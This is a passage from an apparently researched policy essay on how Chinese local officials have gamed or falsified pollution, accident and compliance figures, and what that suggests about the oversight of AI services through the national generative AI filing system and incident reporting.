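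Rare failures take many tests to detect. Suppose an emergency hotline's AI system gives dangerous advice in one call out of 10,000. A test of 500 calls would miss the problem about 95 per cent of the time. If the hotline took a million calls a year, about 100 callers would get dangerous advice. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching even one bad answer, the city would need about 30,000 test calls and someone competent to judge the answers. A superior reading a report of the 500-call test could not tell a safe system from a dangerous one that had passed.

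Effort on the easy duties is useful. For example, a simple scan would have revealed the OpenClaw installations that were open to the public internet. But superiors who see full marks for patching and logging may assume that the other duties are being done well too.

### When fear of blame protects safety

The best objection to the argument so far is that Chinese officials also fear punishment. *The psychology of local officials* (2018) argues that the target system makes officials feel they must avoid any error or failure. A mayor who fears punishment might check AI systems thoroughly even if the checks earn no points, because one public disaster could end the mayor's career.

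Suppose the mayor with 100 hours would lose 25,000 points if blamed for an AI accident, and each hour of checking lowers the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point. If superiors always trace accidents to the mayor, an hour of checking is worth an extra 25 points. With the reward for launching at 40, the mayor then checks for 45 hours instead of 20, which is more than when the reward was 20 and the mayor did not fear blame. If superiors trace only one accident in five to the mayor, the extra value falls to 5 points and the mayor checks for 25 hours.

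Fear therefore protects unmeasured safety work best when a failure is visible and superiors can trace it to a particular official. Jia and Nie's draft has some evidence from mines, where death rates were lower in provinces that published more newspapers per person. They call this finding very preliminary because newspaper numbers are a rough measure of exposure.

Leaders often spend only a few years in a post, so a mayor has less to fear from a fault that will surface after the next transfer. When a fault does surface, if investigators mainly check whether the files are complete, officials who fear blame will work on the files rather than on safety.

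Fear can also stop motivating officials once they are safe from punishment. Cao, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Contracts, Multitasking, and Incentives*, studied daily air quality in prefectures that had to meet a minimum standard each year while also competing on growth. Once a city was certain to meet its target for the year, its air got significantly worse. Similarly, fear would push a city to meet a requirement that 90 per cent of an AI system's output pass a content check, but not to aim for 99 per cent.

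By contrast, air quality tended to improve in cities that were already certain to miss their target. This would be odd if officials cared only about passing, but they may also have wanted to limit the consequences of failing, or to look diligent before superiors asked questions. The improvement was weaker in cities under more pressure for economic growth, so even officials who feared blame seem to have weighed it against growth.

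Officials who fear missing their targets may also spend little time on risks that no target covers. Emerald's *Pressure on officials will hinder policy in China* (2018) predicted that high pressure and a lack of rewards would make officials indifferent to work without targets.

On this reasoning, fear of blame should improve safety most for driverless vehicles and drones, because a crash happens in public and everyone knows which city issued the permit. This fear did not prevent the Wuhan taxi outage, but outsiders cannot judge whether more checking by the city would have, because no cause has been published. Fear of blame should improve safety least for AI in offices, such as a chatbot that cites a false rule in a reply to a resident. The resident may never find out, and if the mistake is discovered, the blame will probably fall on the junior official who signed the letter.

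## Falsified monitoring data and paper compliance with AI rules

Officials have reason to keep complete files to avoid blame and to report good figures to win promotion, whether or not the figures are true. Researchers have tested the accuracy of official figures most thoroughly for air pollution, because they could compare the official readings with data from satellites and better monitors. AI safety has no such independent record, so any comparison depends on who writes and who checks each safety record.

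### Blue-sky days

In 2000, China began requiring 113 major cities to publish a daily air pollution index. A day with an index of 100 or less was a "blue-sky day", whatever the colour of the sky, and superiors counted these days when they evaluated local officials. From 2006 to 2010, air quality was worth up to 20 points in a city's yearly environmental assessment:

20 × (p − 30%) / 55%

Here p is the share of blue-sky days in the year. A city earned full marks at 85 per cent and nothing at 30 per cent. In between, each extra blue-sky day added about a tenth of a point. Cities reported their own readings, and a day at 99 earned credit that a day at 101 did not. According to *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, a city also needed 80 per cent blue-sky days to qualify as a "model city" for the environment from 2003, and 85 per cent from 2007.

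Over a long period, a city should have about as many days just above the limit as just below it. In Chengdu in 2007, 52 days fell just below and none just above, according to Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, a draft that a journal published the following year, looked for the same pattern in all 113 cities from 2001 to 2010, using confidential data on each pollutant. For each city they estimated how common days just above the limit were (f⁺) and how common days just below it were (f⁻), and compared the two:

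θ = ln f⁺ − ln f⁻

If nobody interferes, θ should be close to zero. If days just above the limit are half as common as days just below it, θ is −0.69.

PM10 (coarse dust and soot particles) caused about three-quarters of the days that failed to count as blue. Of 111 cities, 61 had a suspicious gap in their PM10 data at the limit, whereas chance alone would produce five or six. Ghanem and Zhang found no comparable evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom decided whether a day counted as blue. This difference makes an innocent explanation harder to believe. Cities did sometimes close factories to reach their targets, but nobody can control a whole city's air precisely enough to stop just under the limit.

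Cities could have manipulated their PM10 data without inventing numbers. A valid daily average needed only 12 hours of readings, so a city could discard the worst hours and blame faulty equipment. Suspicious readings were most common on calm days with good visibility, when residents were least likely to doubt them.

The test misses other forms of cheating, such as subtracting the same amount from every reading. It also doesn't show how many days of data a city falsified. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation*, later estimated that between 4 and 16.8 per cent of Beijing's reported blue-sky days were false, depending on the year, for a total of about 208 days over the decade.

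### When readings went straight to the central government

Until 2012, local environmental bureaus collected the readings and passed them up without validation. Over the next two years, the central government connected the monitors to a system that sent it readings in real time. The instruments for PM10 stayed the same, so a sudden rise in reported PM10 on the day of the connection would have to come from a change in the reporting or in the air itself.

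*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019 working paper, journal version 2022) compared reported pollution before and after 654 stations in 123 cities switched to automatic monitoring. Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, to an average of about 100, and stayed up. Satellite measurements of haze did not jump, so cities had on average been reporting about two-thirds of the true level.

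Many cities seem to have reported honestly. Greenstone and colleagues could make separate estimates for 74 cities and found a statistically clear rise in 33. The rise exceeded 75 micrograms in 12 of those.

Greenstone and colleagues found that poorer and more polluted cities under-reported pollution more, whereas Ghanem and Zhang had found stronger signs of manipulation in richer cities. The results may be compatible, because Ghanem and Zhang ranked cities by how confident they could be that a city had reported days above the pollution limit as below it, while Greenstone and colleagues measured how much pollution each city had hidden. But the results give little indication of whether a rich city or a poor one is more likely to falsify its AI records.

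False readings also affected how people protected themselves. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply once the connected monitors began reporting data, and stayed higher. Publicity about the new system may have caused some of the rise.

### Power plants that reported cleaner smoke

Companies also report to regulators, and their reports can become less reliable when a rule becomes harder to meet. In July 2014 China cut the limit on sulphur dioxide in the smoke of existing coal power plants from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places, and to 50 in "key regions", which were more polluted and more densely populated. Monitors in the chimneys sent hourly readings to public websites.

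*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the SO2 readings that coal plants reported with NASA satellite data. It focused on 35 fairly isolated plants, because a satellite cannot easily separate the emissions of neighbouring plants. Outside the key regions, plants reported a 32.5 per cent fall and the satellite data showed a 20.8 per cent fall, though the two figures almost matched for the most isolated plants. In the key regions, plants reported a 51 per cent fall, but the satellite data showed no change.

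Other factories nearby had not become dirtier, so their pollution could not have hidden a real improvement at the plants. Plants in the key regions also reported much better compliance after gaps in their data that lasted 19 days on average. Karplus and colleagues consider falsification plausible but cannot prove it, because a plant could also have moved production to dirtier boilers that had no monitor, which would leave the air no cleaner even if every reading was accurate.

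The finding for the key regions rests on 190 monthly observations, which implies only seven or eight plants. Two years after the deadline, nearly half of the plants in the key regions still exceeded the new limit by their own readings. It is more surprising that they reported this because the penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for breaking the limit. Officials in Tangshan, a steel city in Hebei, later made arrests over steel plants that had fabricated their environmental records, according to the online magazine Sixth Tone.

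### Tampering in Linfen

Sending data directly to Beijing makes it hard to change a reading afterwards, but does not stop someone from interfering with the monitor itself. In Linfen, a city in the coal province of Shanxi, people tampered with the six automatic monitoring stations more than 100 times between April 2017 and March 2018, according to China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data* (2018). Shine's *North China city criticized for environmental offenses* reports nearly 100.

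Linfen's then head of environmental protection helped to falsify the city's air-quality data in a scheme that ran for almost a year at monitoring stations designed to prevent tampering. On 30 May 2018 a court sentenced him and four others to between six months and two years in prison. Another 11 people received four to six months in a house of detention, according to Zou (2018), in *China to get tough with environmental data manipulation*. The environment ministry called the tampering well organised and summoned the head of the city.

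Officials in Xi'an also tampered with one of the city's 13 state-controlled monitoring stations, which sent its data to the national centre every hour. China's courts now use the prosecution as a guiding case, summarised in InforMEA, a database of environmental law. The ministry has complained that local governments "act as both player and referee" in monitoring emissions, Shepherd reported for Reuters. It has also found that mist cannons, which spray fine water droplets to clear dust, interfered with monitors, but did not reveal how much they changed the readings, according to Caixin's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018).

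Stories like these attract attention but may not be typical. Regulators told Greenstone and colleagues that the usual methods were selective reporting and deliberate misreporting, which require no equipment and leave less evidence.

Cities can also improve the air for a short time without falsifying anything. A study of 189 cities, reported by the Canadian business paper BIV, found that air pollution was about 4.8 per cent lower than usual during the annual local political meetings, which last about five days. It was 8.2 per cent higher than usual in the five days after the meetings. The readings were presumably accurate, but officials had prepared for the days of the meetings.

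### Other false figures

Gao (2015), in *Pernicious Manipulation of Performance Measures in China's Cadre Evaluation System*, distinguishes benign gaming of targets from a pernicious kind that sacrifices the public interest. Gao attributes the pernicious kind to superiors imposing targets, judging officials only by results, and strongly rewarding those who meet the targets. Gao argues that the system in practice forces officials to misrepresent their work, even when they know this harms the public.

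In 2022 and 2023, some counties in Shanxi gave towns and districts hard targets for new business registrations and evaluated them on the yearly total. Local governments got residents to register fake businesses and cancelled some of them after the evaluation, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s anti-graft watchdog calls out local governments for ‘diseases’ of bogus businesses*. One person registered more than 20. On Gao's distinction, this looks closer to benign gaming than under-reporting smog does, because fake registrations don't directly harm people's health. *Bureaucrats, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation* finds that city leaders also exaggerate economic performance, most of all in the last year of their first term, and that this raises their chances of promotion.

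AI adoption rates most resemble the old smog readings, because the departments that promote AI will probably supply them. Logs of AI incidents and signatures for human review are also easy to falsify, since the office that produces them has the most to lose from an honest record. It is not known whether officials do falsify them. The main national safety check on generative AI is different because the central regulator makes the final decision.

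### How a company files a generative AI service

China has required public generative AI services to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, since it adopted interim rules in 2023. The duty covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes public chatbots and image generators. Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau, in *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, describes the procedure:

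1. The company contacts the provincial office of the regulator and obtains a filing form.
2. It prepares its documents. These include a description of the model and its training data, a safety assessment, a privacy policy, the rules its staff used to label data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It tests the model itself, writes up the results and sets up accounts for the regulators. Some accounts have the company's extra content filters on, and others have them off.
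4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model through these accounts. If the model fails, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and submits it again.
5. The provincial office passes the application to the central regulator, which reviews the documents again and makes its own technical assessment. A company that fails here has to start a new filing.
6. The central regulator issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list. The company displays the number on its website or app.

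The accounts without filters are a sensible precaution, because they show regulators how the model behaves when the filters miss something. The procedure is also harder to fake than the old smog readings, which nobody outside the city checked, because regulators run tests themselves. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by a Beijing-based organisation, compares the process to licensing.

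A company whose product uses a model that someone else has already filed only has to register the product with the regulator's local office, and does not have to submit a safety assessment. By the end of October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 products, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Companies made 133 of these filings and 224 of these registrations in September and October.

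The shorter route saves regulators from testing the same model hundreds of times. But some risks come from what a company builds around a model. A chatbot that answers questions about medicines can give dangerous advice if its maker connected it to an outdated drug list, even when the underlying model passed every test.

### What the test covers

The company tests its model with questions based on a generative AI security document. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the document in February 2024 and then began turning it into a national standard. According to Concordia AI, it mainly covers discrimination, commercial violations and content that violates "core socialist values". It also mentions long-term risks, such as AI systems that deceive people or copy themselves, but the filing assessment focuses on content.

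The 90 per cent pass mark for generated content, which Chongqing copied into its AI plan, allows up to one answer in ten to fail. A model can also pass while giving wrong answers about law or medicine, because the test mostly measures other things.

A filing number can mislead people about what regulators checked. Beijing's 2024 "model vouchers", for example, refunded part of the cost when companies, schools and hospitals used someone else's AI model, including for medicine, transport and justice. *模型券奖励政策申报说明*, from the city's economy and information technology bureau, required the model to be on file with the central regulator. This was the only condition about the model's safety. Applicants also had to promise that they had no major safety accidents in the previous three years, and those that installed a model on their own computers had to report where they used it and what it achieved.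 The rules did not require hospitals to show that anyone had tested the model on medical questions.

Much local AI does not have to be filed. The filing requirement covers services to the public, so it probably would not apply to a tool that officials use only inside their own office. Driverless taxis need other permits.

### Money and prestige for filing

Some local governments pay companies that complete a filing. Chongqing gives a company 500,000 yuan for its first filing, under a scheme that runs to the end of 2027. *重庆市进一步推进软件和信息服务业“满天星”行动计划若干政策*, issued by the city's economy and information technology commission (2025), lists the payment under support for developing AI agents. Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, pays up to 1 million yuan for a first filing, and the city and district share the cost equally. In Haizhu, companies with a filing can also apply for help with computing costs,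 and their new subsidiaries can get help with rent.

Local governments also publicise their numbers of filed AI models. In January 2026 Beijing announced that it ranked first in the country, with more than 200, and reported this alongside the size of its AI industry (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide*, 2026). Zhang, Yu and Zhang's *拼抢新赛道!2026年各地拓展“人工智能+”有何新动向?* (2026), a Xinhua survey of provincial government reports, listed Beijing's lead in filed models among the year's achievements in AI, alongside Zhejiang's AI revenue. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) lists an announcement that Beijing had gained two more filed services. Shanghai and Guangdong publish their own counts.

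Beijing claimed to have 35 per cent of all filings and registrations in the country. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives national totals of 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025, which would put Beijing's share at about 30 per cent. The city may have used an older national total, and an error of this size is harmless, but it suggests that officials treat the number as publicity.

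### Do the rewards make AI safer?

The best argument for paying companies to file is that unfiled companies are not tested at all, and even a narrow test is better than none. Filing takes time and staff, and a small company may not see what it gains. Chongqing's money gives such a company a reason to let regulators examine its model. Beijing's vouchers went further and gave customers a reason to choose a model that regulators had examined.

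Chongqing's industry officials can offer money for filings, but the central regulator decides who passes. A local government therefore cannot create a filing as easily as Shanxi's officials created businesses. For blue-sky days, by contrast, the city that wanted the points also reported the readings.

However, the provincial office makes the first assessment, and its government may want a high total. In February 2026 Beijing officials announced that the city had 216 filed models. "One-on-one" guidance for companies had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Such guidance could help a company fix real faults sooner, but it could also teach the company how to pass, and a shorter average time fits both explanations. The share of Beijing's applications that the central regulator rejects would be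 more informative, because a rise would suggest that the city was submitting weaker ones.

Companies also receive the money only for their first filing, so one that has received its 500,000 yuan earns nothing more from the scheme by testing its service again after a year. Haizhu does a little better, because some of its later rewards for growing companies require that they have had no major safety accident. But this also gives companies a financial reason to conceal accidents.

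Outright fraud therefore seems less likely in the filings than in the smog data. A bigger risk is that a city treats passing a narrow test once as proof that a service is safe, and then counts it as an achievement. The evidence for this is circumstantial. Cities advertise the totals, and the rewards stop at the first filing, but neither fact shows that regulators have lowered their standards.

### After the filing number

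Companies often update their AI models, and an update can make a model behave differently from the one that regulators tested. The rules require companies to report changes to their filings. The regulator's notice for September and October 2026 records one such change, when 1,112 services were on file at the start of September.

Probably more than one of them changed significantly. Companies may not have to report many updates, in which case a filing may describe a version of the service that no longer exists, or they may be failing to report updates that they should. The notice does not describe the one change, so it is unclear which explanation is right. A company could also keep its filters strict during the assessment and loosen them afterwards to please users, much as cities had cleaner air during their political meetings. Regulators or researchers would have to test the public version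 later to detect this.

The national total of filed services is cumulative, so it includes services that have since shut down or become unsafe. It stood at 302 at the end of 2024, according to Concordia AI. Companies filed another 446 services in 2025, and the total at the end of that year was 748, exactly the sum of the two.

Copied safety assessments would be direct evidence of paper compliance, but outsiders would have difficulty finding them. The Guangzhou guide provides for publishing a company's filing number but not its assessment. The nearest documented case of copying is between governments, where Baotou's AI safety duties match Chongqing's almost word for word. Companies could easily do the same with assessments that only regulators read, though this is only a suspicion.

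There is more evidence that regulators punish companies. In July 2026 the central regulator announced that the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Even if every filed and registered service in the country had been among them, more than 11,000 of the products would have had neither a filing nor a registration. This supports the argument for bringing companies into the system, and the threat of removal may persuade more of them to file than Chongqing's money does. But because most of these products were outside the system, the total is little evidence of how often regulators recheck a service that has already filed or registered.

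## Hidden deaths: what accident quotas did to reporting

Workplace deaths offer the closest available test of the prediction that officials will hide more AI incidents as the penalties for them grow. In 2004 the central government began setting yearly limits on accidental deaths for each province, with career penalties for officials who exceeded them. Researchers can therefore study how reporting changed after the penalties began.

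### How the death toll decides who investigates

The State Council's *Regulations on the Reporting, Investigation and Handling of Work Safety Accidents* (2007) divide accidents into four grades by deaths, serious injuries or direct economic losses. Any one of the three measures is enough to put an accident in a higher grade. The grade determines which level of government investigates.

| Grade | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct losses (yuan) | Investigator |
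|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | up to 2 | up to 9 | under 10 million | county |
| Larger | 3 to 9 | 10 to 49 | 10 million to under 50 million | prefecture |
| Major | 10 to 29 | 50 to 99 | 50 million to under 100 million | province |
| Especially major | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more | State Council, or a department it authorises |

Worse accidents are also reported to higher levels of government. A company has one hour to tell the county government, and each level of government has two hours to tell the next. Reports of one or two deaths need only reach the prefecture, but reports of three or more go to the province and reports of ten or more go to Beijing. If an injured worker dies within 30 days (seven for road accidents and fires) and the new toll changes the accident's grade, a higher government may start its own investigation.

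The death toll helps determine which government investigates an accident. This matters to local officials because the investigators' report must assign responsibility and propose punishments. When two workers die, the county government picks the team, which may have to judge the county's own safety inspectors. When ten die, the province picks it. Investigators must not have a direct interest in the accident, and a higher government can take over any case, so a low death toll doesn't guarantee a friendly inquiry. Most county leaders would presumably still prefer a county investigation.

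A company's fine hardly changes at the thresholds. The Ministry of Emergency Management's *生产安全事故罚款处罚规定* (2024), the current schedule of fines, sets a fine of 1.5 to 2 million yuan for a company responsible for nine deaths and 2 to 4 million for ten. The fine for the company's boss rises more sharply. A boss who neglected safety duties is fined 60 per cent of the previous year's income after nine deaths, 80 per cent after ten and 100 per cent after thirty.

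### The death ceilings

Responsibility for workplace safety was poorly defined before 2004, and local officials cared mostly about growth. *Death versus GDP!* (Chan and Gao, 2012) describes the limits on deaths, which officials called fatality indicators, as a prudent attempt to fix both problems. Around 80 per cent of work-related accidents between 2004 and 2007 happened on the roads, and only 4.3 per cent in coal mines, which attract most of the attention. Planners tended to leave road accidents out of the limits in 2004 because they did not know how to add up crashes with such different causes, but they included them from 2005. The penalties for accidents reached far beyond governors. Chan and Gao cite a Xinhua report that the authorities punished nearly 30,000 people over workplace accidents in 2009.

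The main study of the limits is *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017). Each province received a "death ceiling" for each category of accident, and exceeding a ceiling would hold back its officials' promotions. Fisman and Wang compared the deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings.

Their test resembles the one Ghanem and Zhang used on smog readings. Suppose a province has a ceiling of 200 deaths and its roads and factories are dangerous enough to kill about 200 people a year. If the accidents are independent of one another, chance alone will move the yearly total by about 14 in either direction, so it should land just above the ceiling about as often as just below. Fisman and Wang instead found a sharp break at the ceiling in every category of accidental death, with provinces reporting totals just under it far more often than totals just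 over it.

A province can also stay under its ceiling without hiding deaths, for example by closing mines in December when the count gets close. That might explain a break in mining deaths, but it explains road deaths less well, because a governor cannot simply stop fatal crashes for the last two weeks of the year. Fisman and Wang call the break "suggestive of manipulation", which seems about as strong as the evidence allows. The break does not show how many deaths went unreported, or whether a company, a county or the province left them out.

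Fisman and Wang also checked whether provinces overreported deaths. This year's deaths help determine next year's ceiling, so a province with an unusually safe year has a reason to report extra deaths to keep its next ceiling high. Economists call this a ratchet effect. Fisman and Wang found no evidence of it, perhaps because officials who expect to move on in a few years see little point in protecting a successor's target.

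More encouragingly, Fisman and Wang find that accidental deaths fell further in provinces that also gave municipal officials incentives to improve safety. They suggest that incentives at different levels of government reinforce one another. This makes sense, since a governor can do little about a dangerous workshop if the mayor has no reason to inspect it. But the comparison uses reported deaths, and the incentives give mayors a reason to underreport them. Leaders in these provinces may also have cared more about safety already. The larger fall is therefore some evidence that the incentives saved lives, though it cannot show how many.

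Chan and Gao also reached a mixed conclusion. They take the decline in work-related deaths as evidence that the indicators worked, but associate the indicators with more dishonest reporting of death tolls. They add that the number of very serious accidents fluctuated. This may help show whether the whole decline was real, because a disaster with dozens of victims is hard to hide, and one might expect a real decline to include the largest accidents as well as the small ones. But disasters are rare enough that their number would vary from year to year even in a country that was becoming safer.

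Fisman said in an interview with the American Economic Association that anyone designing incentives for safety inspectors should imagine being the inspector, and ask both how they would make things safer and how they would manipulate the measure.

### Fewer deaths during political meetings

Officials can cut real deaths when they want to. *The impact of political cycle* (Nie, Jiang and Wang, 2013) uses monthly provincial data from 2000 to 2010 to study coal mining around the "two sessions", the yearly meetings of the provincial legislatures and advisory bodies. Accidents and casualties were significantly lower during the meetings, when local governments wanted calm.

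The reduction in accidents seems to have come from restricting production. The mines themselves had not become safer, so the danger returned when the miners went back to work. Similarly, other researchers found that the air was cleaner during local political meetings. Accidents fell more in provinces with more media exposure, and in those where the vice-governor in charge of safety could hope for another term.

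Lower production is a better explanation than concealment for most of the dip. Officials do have more reason to suppress bad news in a politically sensitive month. But if newspapers made accidents harder to hide, concealment alone should produce a smaller dip in provinces with more media exposure, and Nie and colleagues found a larger one. For a mayor with driverless taxis, the equivalent of lowering production would be to keep the cars off the road for a week.

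### Why a harsher penalty can increase concealment

A simple calculation shows how the same policy can prevent accidents and hide them. Suppose a county head learns of a fatal accident. Reporting it will cost R points, in a lower score and a damaged career. Concealing it costs nothing if nobody finds out, but D points if superiors discover it. If p is the chance of discovery, concealing costs p × D on average, so it pays whenever:

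p < R / D

Suppose a county head loses 40 points for reporting an accident and 100 for being caught hiding one. Hiding it then brings a smaller average loss if the chance of being caught is below 40 per cent. A county head who puts the chance at 30 per cent expects to lose an average of 30 points by hiding the accident and a certain 40 by reporting it, and so hides it. The table shows what happens when the central government becomes stricter.

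| Policy | Loss if reported | Loss if discovered | Concealment pays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Harsher penalty for the accident only | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Both penalties raised by 20 points | 60 | 120 | 50% |
| Both penalties raised by half | 60 | 150 | 40% |

Raising only the penalty for accidents makes concealment attractive to more officials. Even adding 20 points to both the accident and concealment penalties strengthens the temptation, because an official's choice depends on the ratio between them. Penalties also have a maximum, so if the accident alone is enough to end a career, the county head has little left to lose by hiding it.

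A death ceiling concentrates this pressure at one point. Well below the ceiling, reporting another death does a province's officials almost no harm. Reporting a death that exceeds the ceiling can lose them their promotions, so R is suddenly large. This calculation would predict the break that Fisman and Wang found at the ceiling.

Harsher penalties also make officials more careful, which the table leaves out. Suppose there are 100 accidents a year, with chances of discovery spread evenly between zero and 100 per cent. At the starting point officials hide 40 accidents and superiors discover 8 of those, so the official count is 68. If the penalty for accidents then rises to 60 and greater care cuts the true number to 80, officials hide 48 and superiors discover about 14 of those, so the official count falls to about 46.

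In this example the official figures show accidents falling by about a third when they really fell by a fifth. The policy still prevented 20 accidents, but a government that looked only at its own figures would overestimate how well it worked.

The formula assumes that officials only weigh the odds and the payoffs, but some would report a death because it is right, or because they fear discovery more than the odds justify.

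The 2024 fines allow a similar calculation for companies, using real numbers. Under the ministry's rules, the regulator fines a company separately for being responsible for an accident and for hiding it, then adds the fines together. If A is the fine for the accident and H the extra fine for hiding it, hiding the accident lowers the company's expected fines when the chance of discovery is below A / (A + H).

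For one death, the midpoint of the fine range is 600,000 yuan for the accident and a further 1.25 million for hiding it, so a company saves money on average by hiding the death if its chance of being caught is below about 32 per cent. For 20 deaths, the midpoints are 8 million and 2.25 million, and the break-even chance rises to 78 per cent. If the concealment hampered the rescue or the investigation, the extra fine for 20 deaths is about 4.25 million and the break-even chance is 65 per cent. The fines are therefore a stronger deterrent to hiding one death than to hiding 20.

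Large accidents are harder to hide. Suppose that each bereaved family has a 5 per cent chance of speaking out, whatever the others do. The truth then emerges 5 per cent of the time after one death and 64 per cent of the time after twenty. These figures are below the respective break-even points of 32 and 78 per cent, so a company that considered only fines would hide either accident. But regulators can also revoke a company's licences, and managers can go to prison. Companies that have hidden accidents anyway have often paid the families, making them less likely to speak out.

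### Three accidents that came to light

In July 2008 a fire at the Lijiawa coal mine in Yu county, in the northern province of Hebei, killed 35 people. The State Council should have investigated it as an accident of the highest grade. But the mine's owner paid the families and had bodies moved, local officials helped to keep the accident quiet, and journalists who learned of it took money for their silence. The accident stayed hidden for more than two months, until someone exposed it online. Central investigators then arrived, the county's Party secretary and county head lost their posts, and courts jailed some of the journalists.

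A gas explosion at the Babao coal mine, in the north-eastern province of Jilin, killed 36 people in March 2013. The company concealed seven of the deaths and admitted 29, one short of the highest accident grade. It may have chosen that number to keep Beijing's investigators away, though it could be a coincidence. Members of the public reported the other seven deaths, and the State Council took over the investigation. Three days after the first explosion, managers sent workers back underground despite a provincial ban, and a second explosion killed 17 more. Police detained managers of the mine and its parent company.

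In the third case, an explosion on 10 January 2021 trapped 22 workers in a gold mine in Qixia, a county-level city in Shandong. The company told the authorities about 30 hours later, although the legal limit was one hour. This concealment may have lasted hours instead of months because a company can hardly rescue 22 people from underground in secret. Rescuers brought out 11 workers alive two weeks after the explosion, while ten died and one remained missing. The province dismissed Qixia's Party secretary and mayor within days. Provincial investigators later faulted both the company and the city's leadership for the late report.

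In all these cases, concealment required many people to stay silent, but the cases have little else in common. Lijiawa and Babao came to light because outsiders spoke up. Otherwise, officials might have kept passing the false version upward indefinitely. Officials at Lijiawa also helped conceal the deaths. In 2013 a spokesman for the national work safety regulator blamed many major fatal accidents on corruption and protection by local governments.

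The central government has tried several times to stop officials from hiding accidents. On 28 March 2007, three years after the ceilings began, the State Council approved the regulations on accident grades and issued a notice ordering severe punishment for concealment. Under the regulations, officials who hide an accident can be disciplined or prosecuted. Concealment was still a concern in January 2024, when the State Council's safety committee issued eight "hard measures" for mines. The year before, the collapse of an open-pit coal mine in Inner Mongolia had killed 53 people. According to an official commentary on the measures, Xi Jinping had called for strict investigation of concealed and falsely reported accidents.

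Local governments can also admit an accident but keep its causes from the public. The Ministry of Emergency Management publishes full reports on accidents that the national level investigates, but its head of investigations, Li Haowen, said in February 2026 that local authorities often withhold theirs. Caixin's *China Pushes Local Officials to Stop Hiding Accident Reports* (2026) cites a fatal 2024 school fire in Henan, whose report came out nearly two years late. The 2007 regulations allow investigators up to 120 days, not counting technical tests, and then give the responsible government 15 days to reply. The ministry now plans random checks and wants to count transparency in local performance reviews.

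Delaying a report does different damage from hiding a death. Superiors already know about the accident, so the officials responsible may still be punished, but other schools cannot fix the same fault until someone tells them what it was.

### Complaints that never reached the province

Concealment also happens one step higher, when an office that knows about a problem decides what to pass on. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, studied leaked emails from the Party's propaganda department in a prefecture in south central China. The department's staff monitored the internet and wrote reports on complaints that were making people angry. The emails contained 643 of these reports, covering 3,423 complaints from 2012 to 2014, and showed which reports the staff had sent to the province and which they had kept inside the prefecture.

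Staff were less likely to pass on complaints that accused the prefecture's government of embezzlement, graft or violence than complaints about matters such as pollution or schools. Complaints about wrongdoing in a county were less likely to reach the province if the county had workplace or birthplace ties to the prefecture's leaders.

According to Stanford News (2018), Pan and Chen considered more innocent explanations, namely that the complaints staff held back were unreliable, based on hearsay or too minor to report to the province. None of these easily explains why an accusation against a well-connected county would be less worth reporting than one against a county without connections.

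The staff misled the province mostly by leaving out complaints, which is harder to punish than reporting a false number. The complaints they did pass on were real. The prefecture censored complaints on its own websites, but most were on sites it did not control, where anyone in the provincial capital could have read them.

Pan and Chen suggest that a superior who lacks the means to monitor subordinates properly may decide to leave things as they are, and can plead ignorance and blame the subordinates if a scandal breaks. By December 2016, Xi's anti-corruption campaign had not implicated any of the prefecture's top officials, including those accused in the complaints.

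The evidence comes from one prefecture and concerns corruption, so we can learn little from it about how often officials hide accidents. The role of personal ties may carry over to AI, though. City governments hold stakes in AI companies and their leaders advertise these companies as achievements, so an official has a reason to treat a complaint about one of them the way staff in J Prefecture treated complaints about a connected county. The official could do this without writing anything false, for example by mentioning a slow chatbot in a monthly report and leaving out a leak of patients' records.

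### What nobody can count

All of this evidence comes from concealment that failed or left a trace. Lijiawa and Babao are known because somebody talked, and Pan and Chen needed a leaked archive. Fisman and Wang could detect manipulation at the ceiling because provinces that hide just enough deaths to pass leave a gap in the figures. A province that hid a tenth of its deaths every year, however far it was from the ceiling, would leave no such gap.

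The number of exposed cases is a poor guide to the number of concealed ones. Exposures may rise in a given year because officials hid more accidents or because the central government looked harder for them. Known cases also overrepresent large accidents, which have more witnesses.

Two independent lists of deaths would allow a rough estimate of the true total. Suppose officials record 60 deaths in a city and hospitals record 50, with 30 names on both lists. Officials recorded 30 of the hospitals' 50 deaths, or 60 per cent. If they recorded the same share of all deaths, the true total is 100. The method would underestimate the total if companies that hide deaths from officials also keep them out of hospital records, as a mine owner who moves bodies might. The error would be largest where concealment is best organised.

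Single deaths in small workplaces are probably the least visible cases. Only one family has to stay quiet, the county investigates its own accident if the death comes out, and one missing death is too few to be noticeable in a province's figures. For a company facing only fines, hiding one death broke even when the chance of discovery was about six times the chance that a single family would speak out.

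## Which AI incidents could be hidden

An AI failure can be easier to hide than a death at work. A company that hides a death has to keep at least one family quiet, but the people harmed by an AI failure may never learn that a computer was involved. Whether a failure becomes known depends on who can see it and whether anyone has a duty to report it.

### The duty to report cybersecurity incidents

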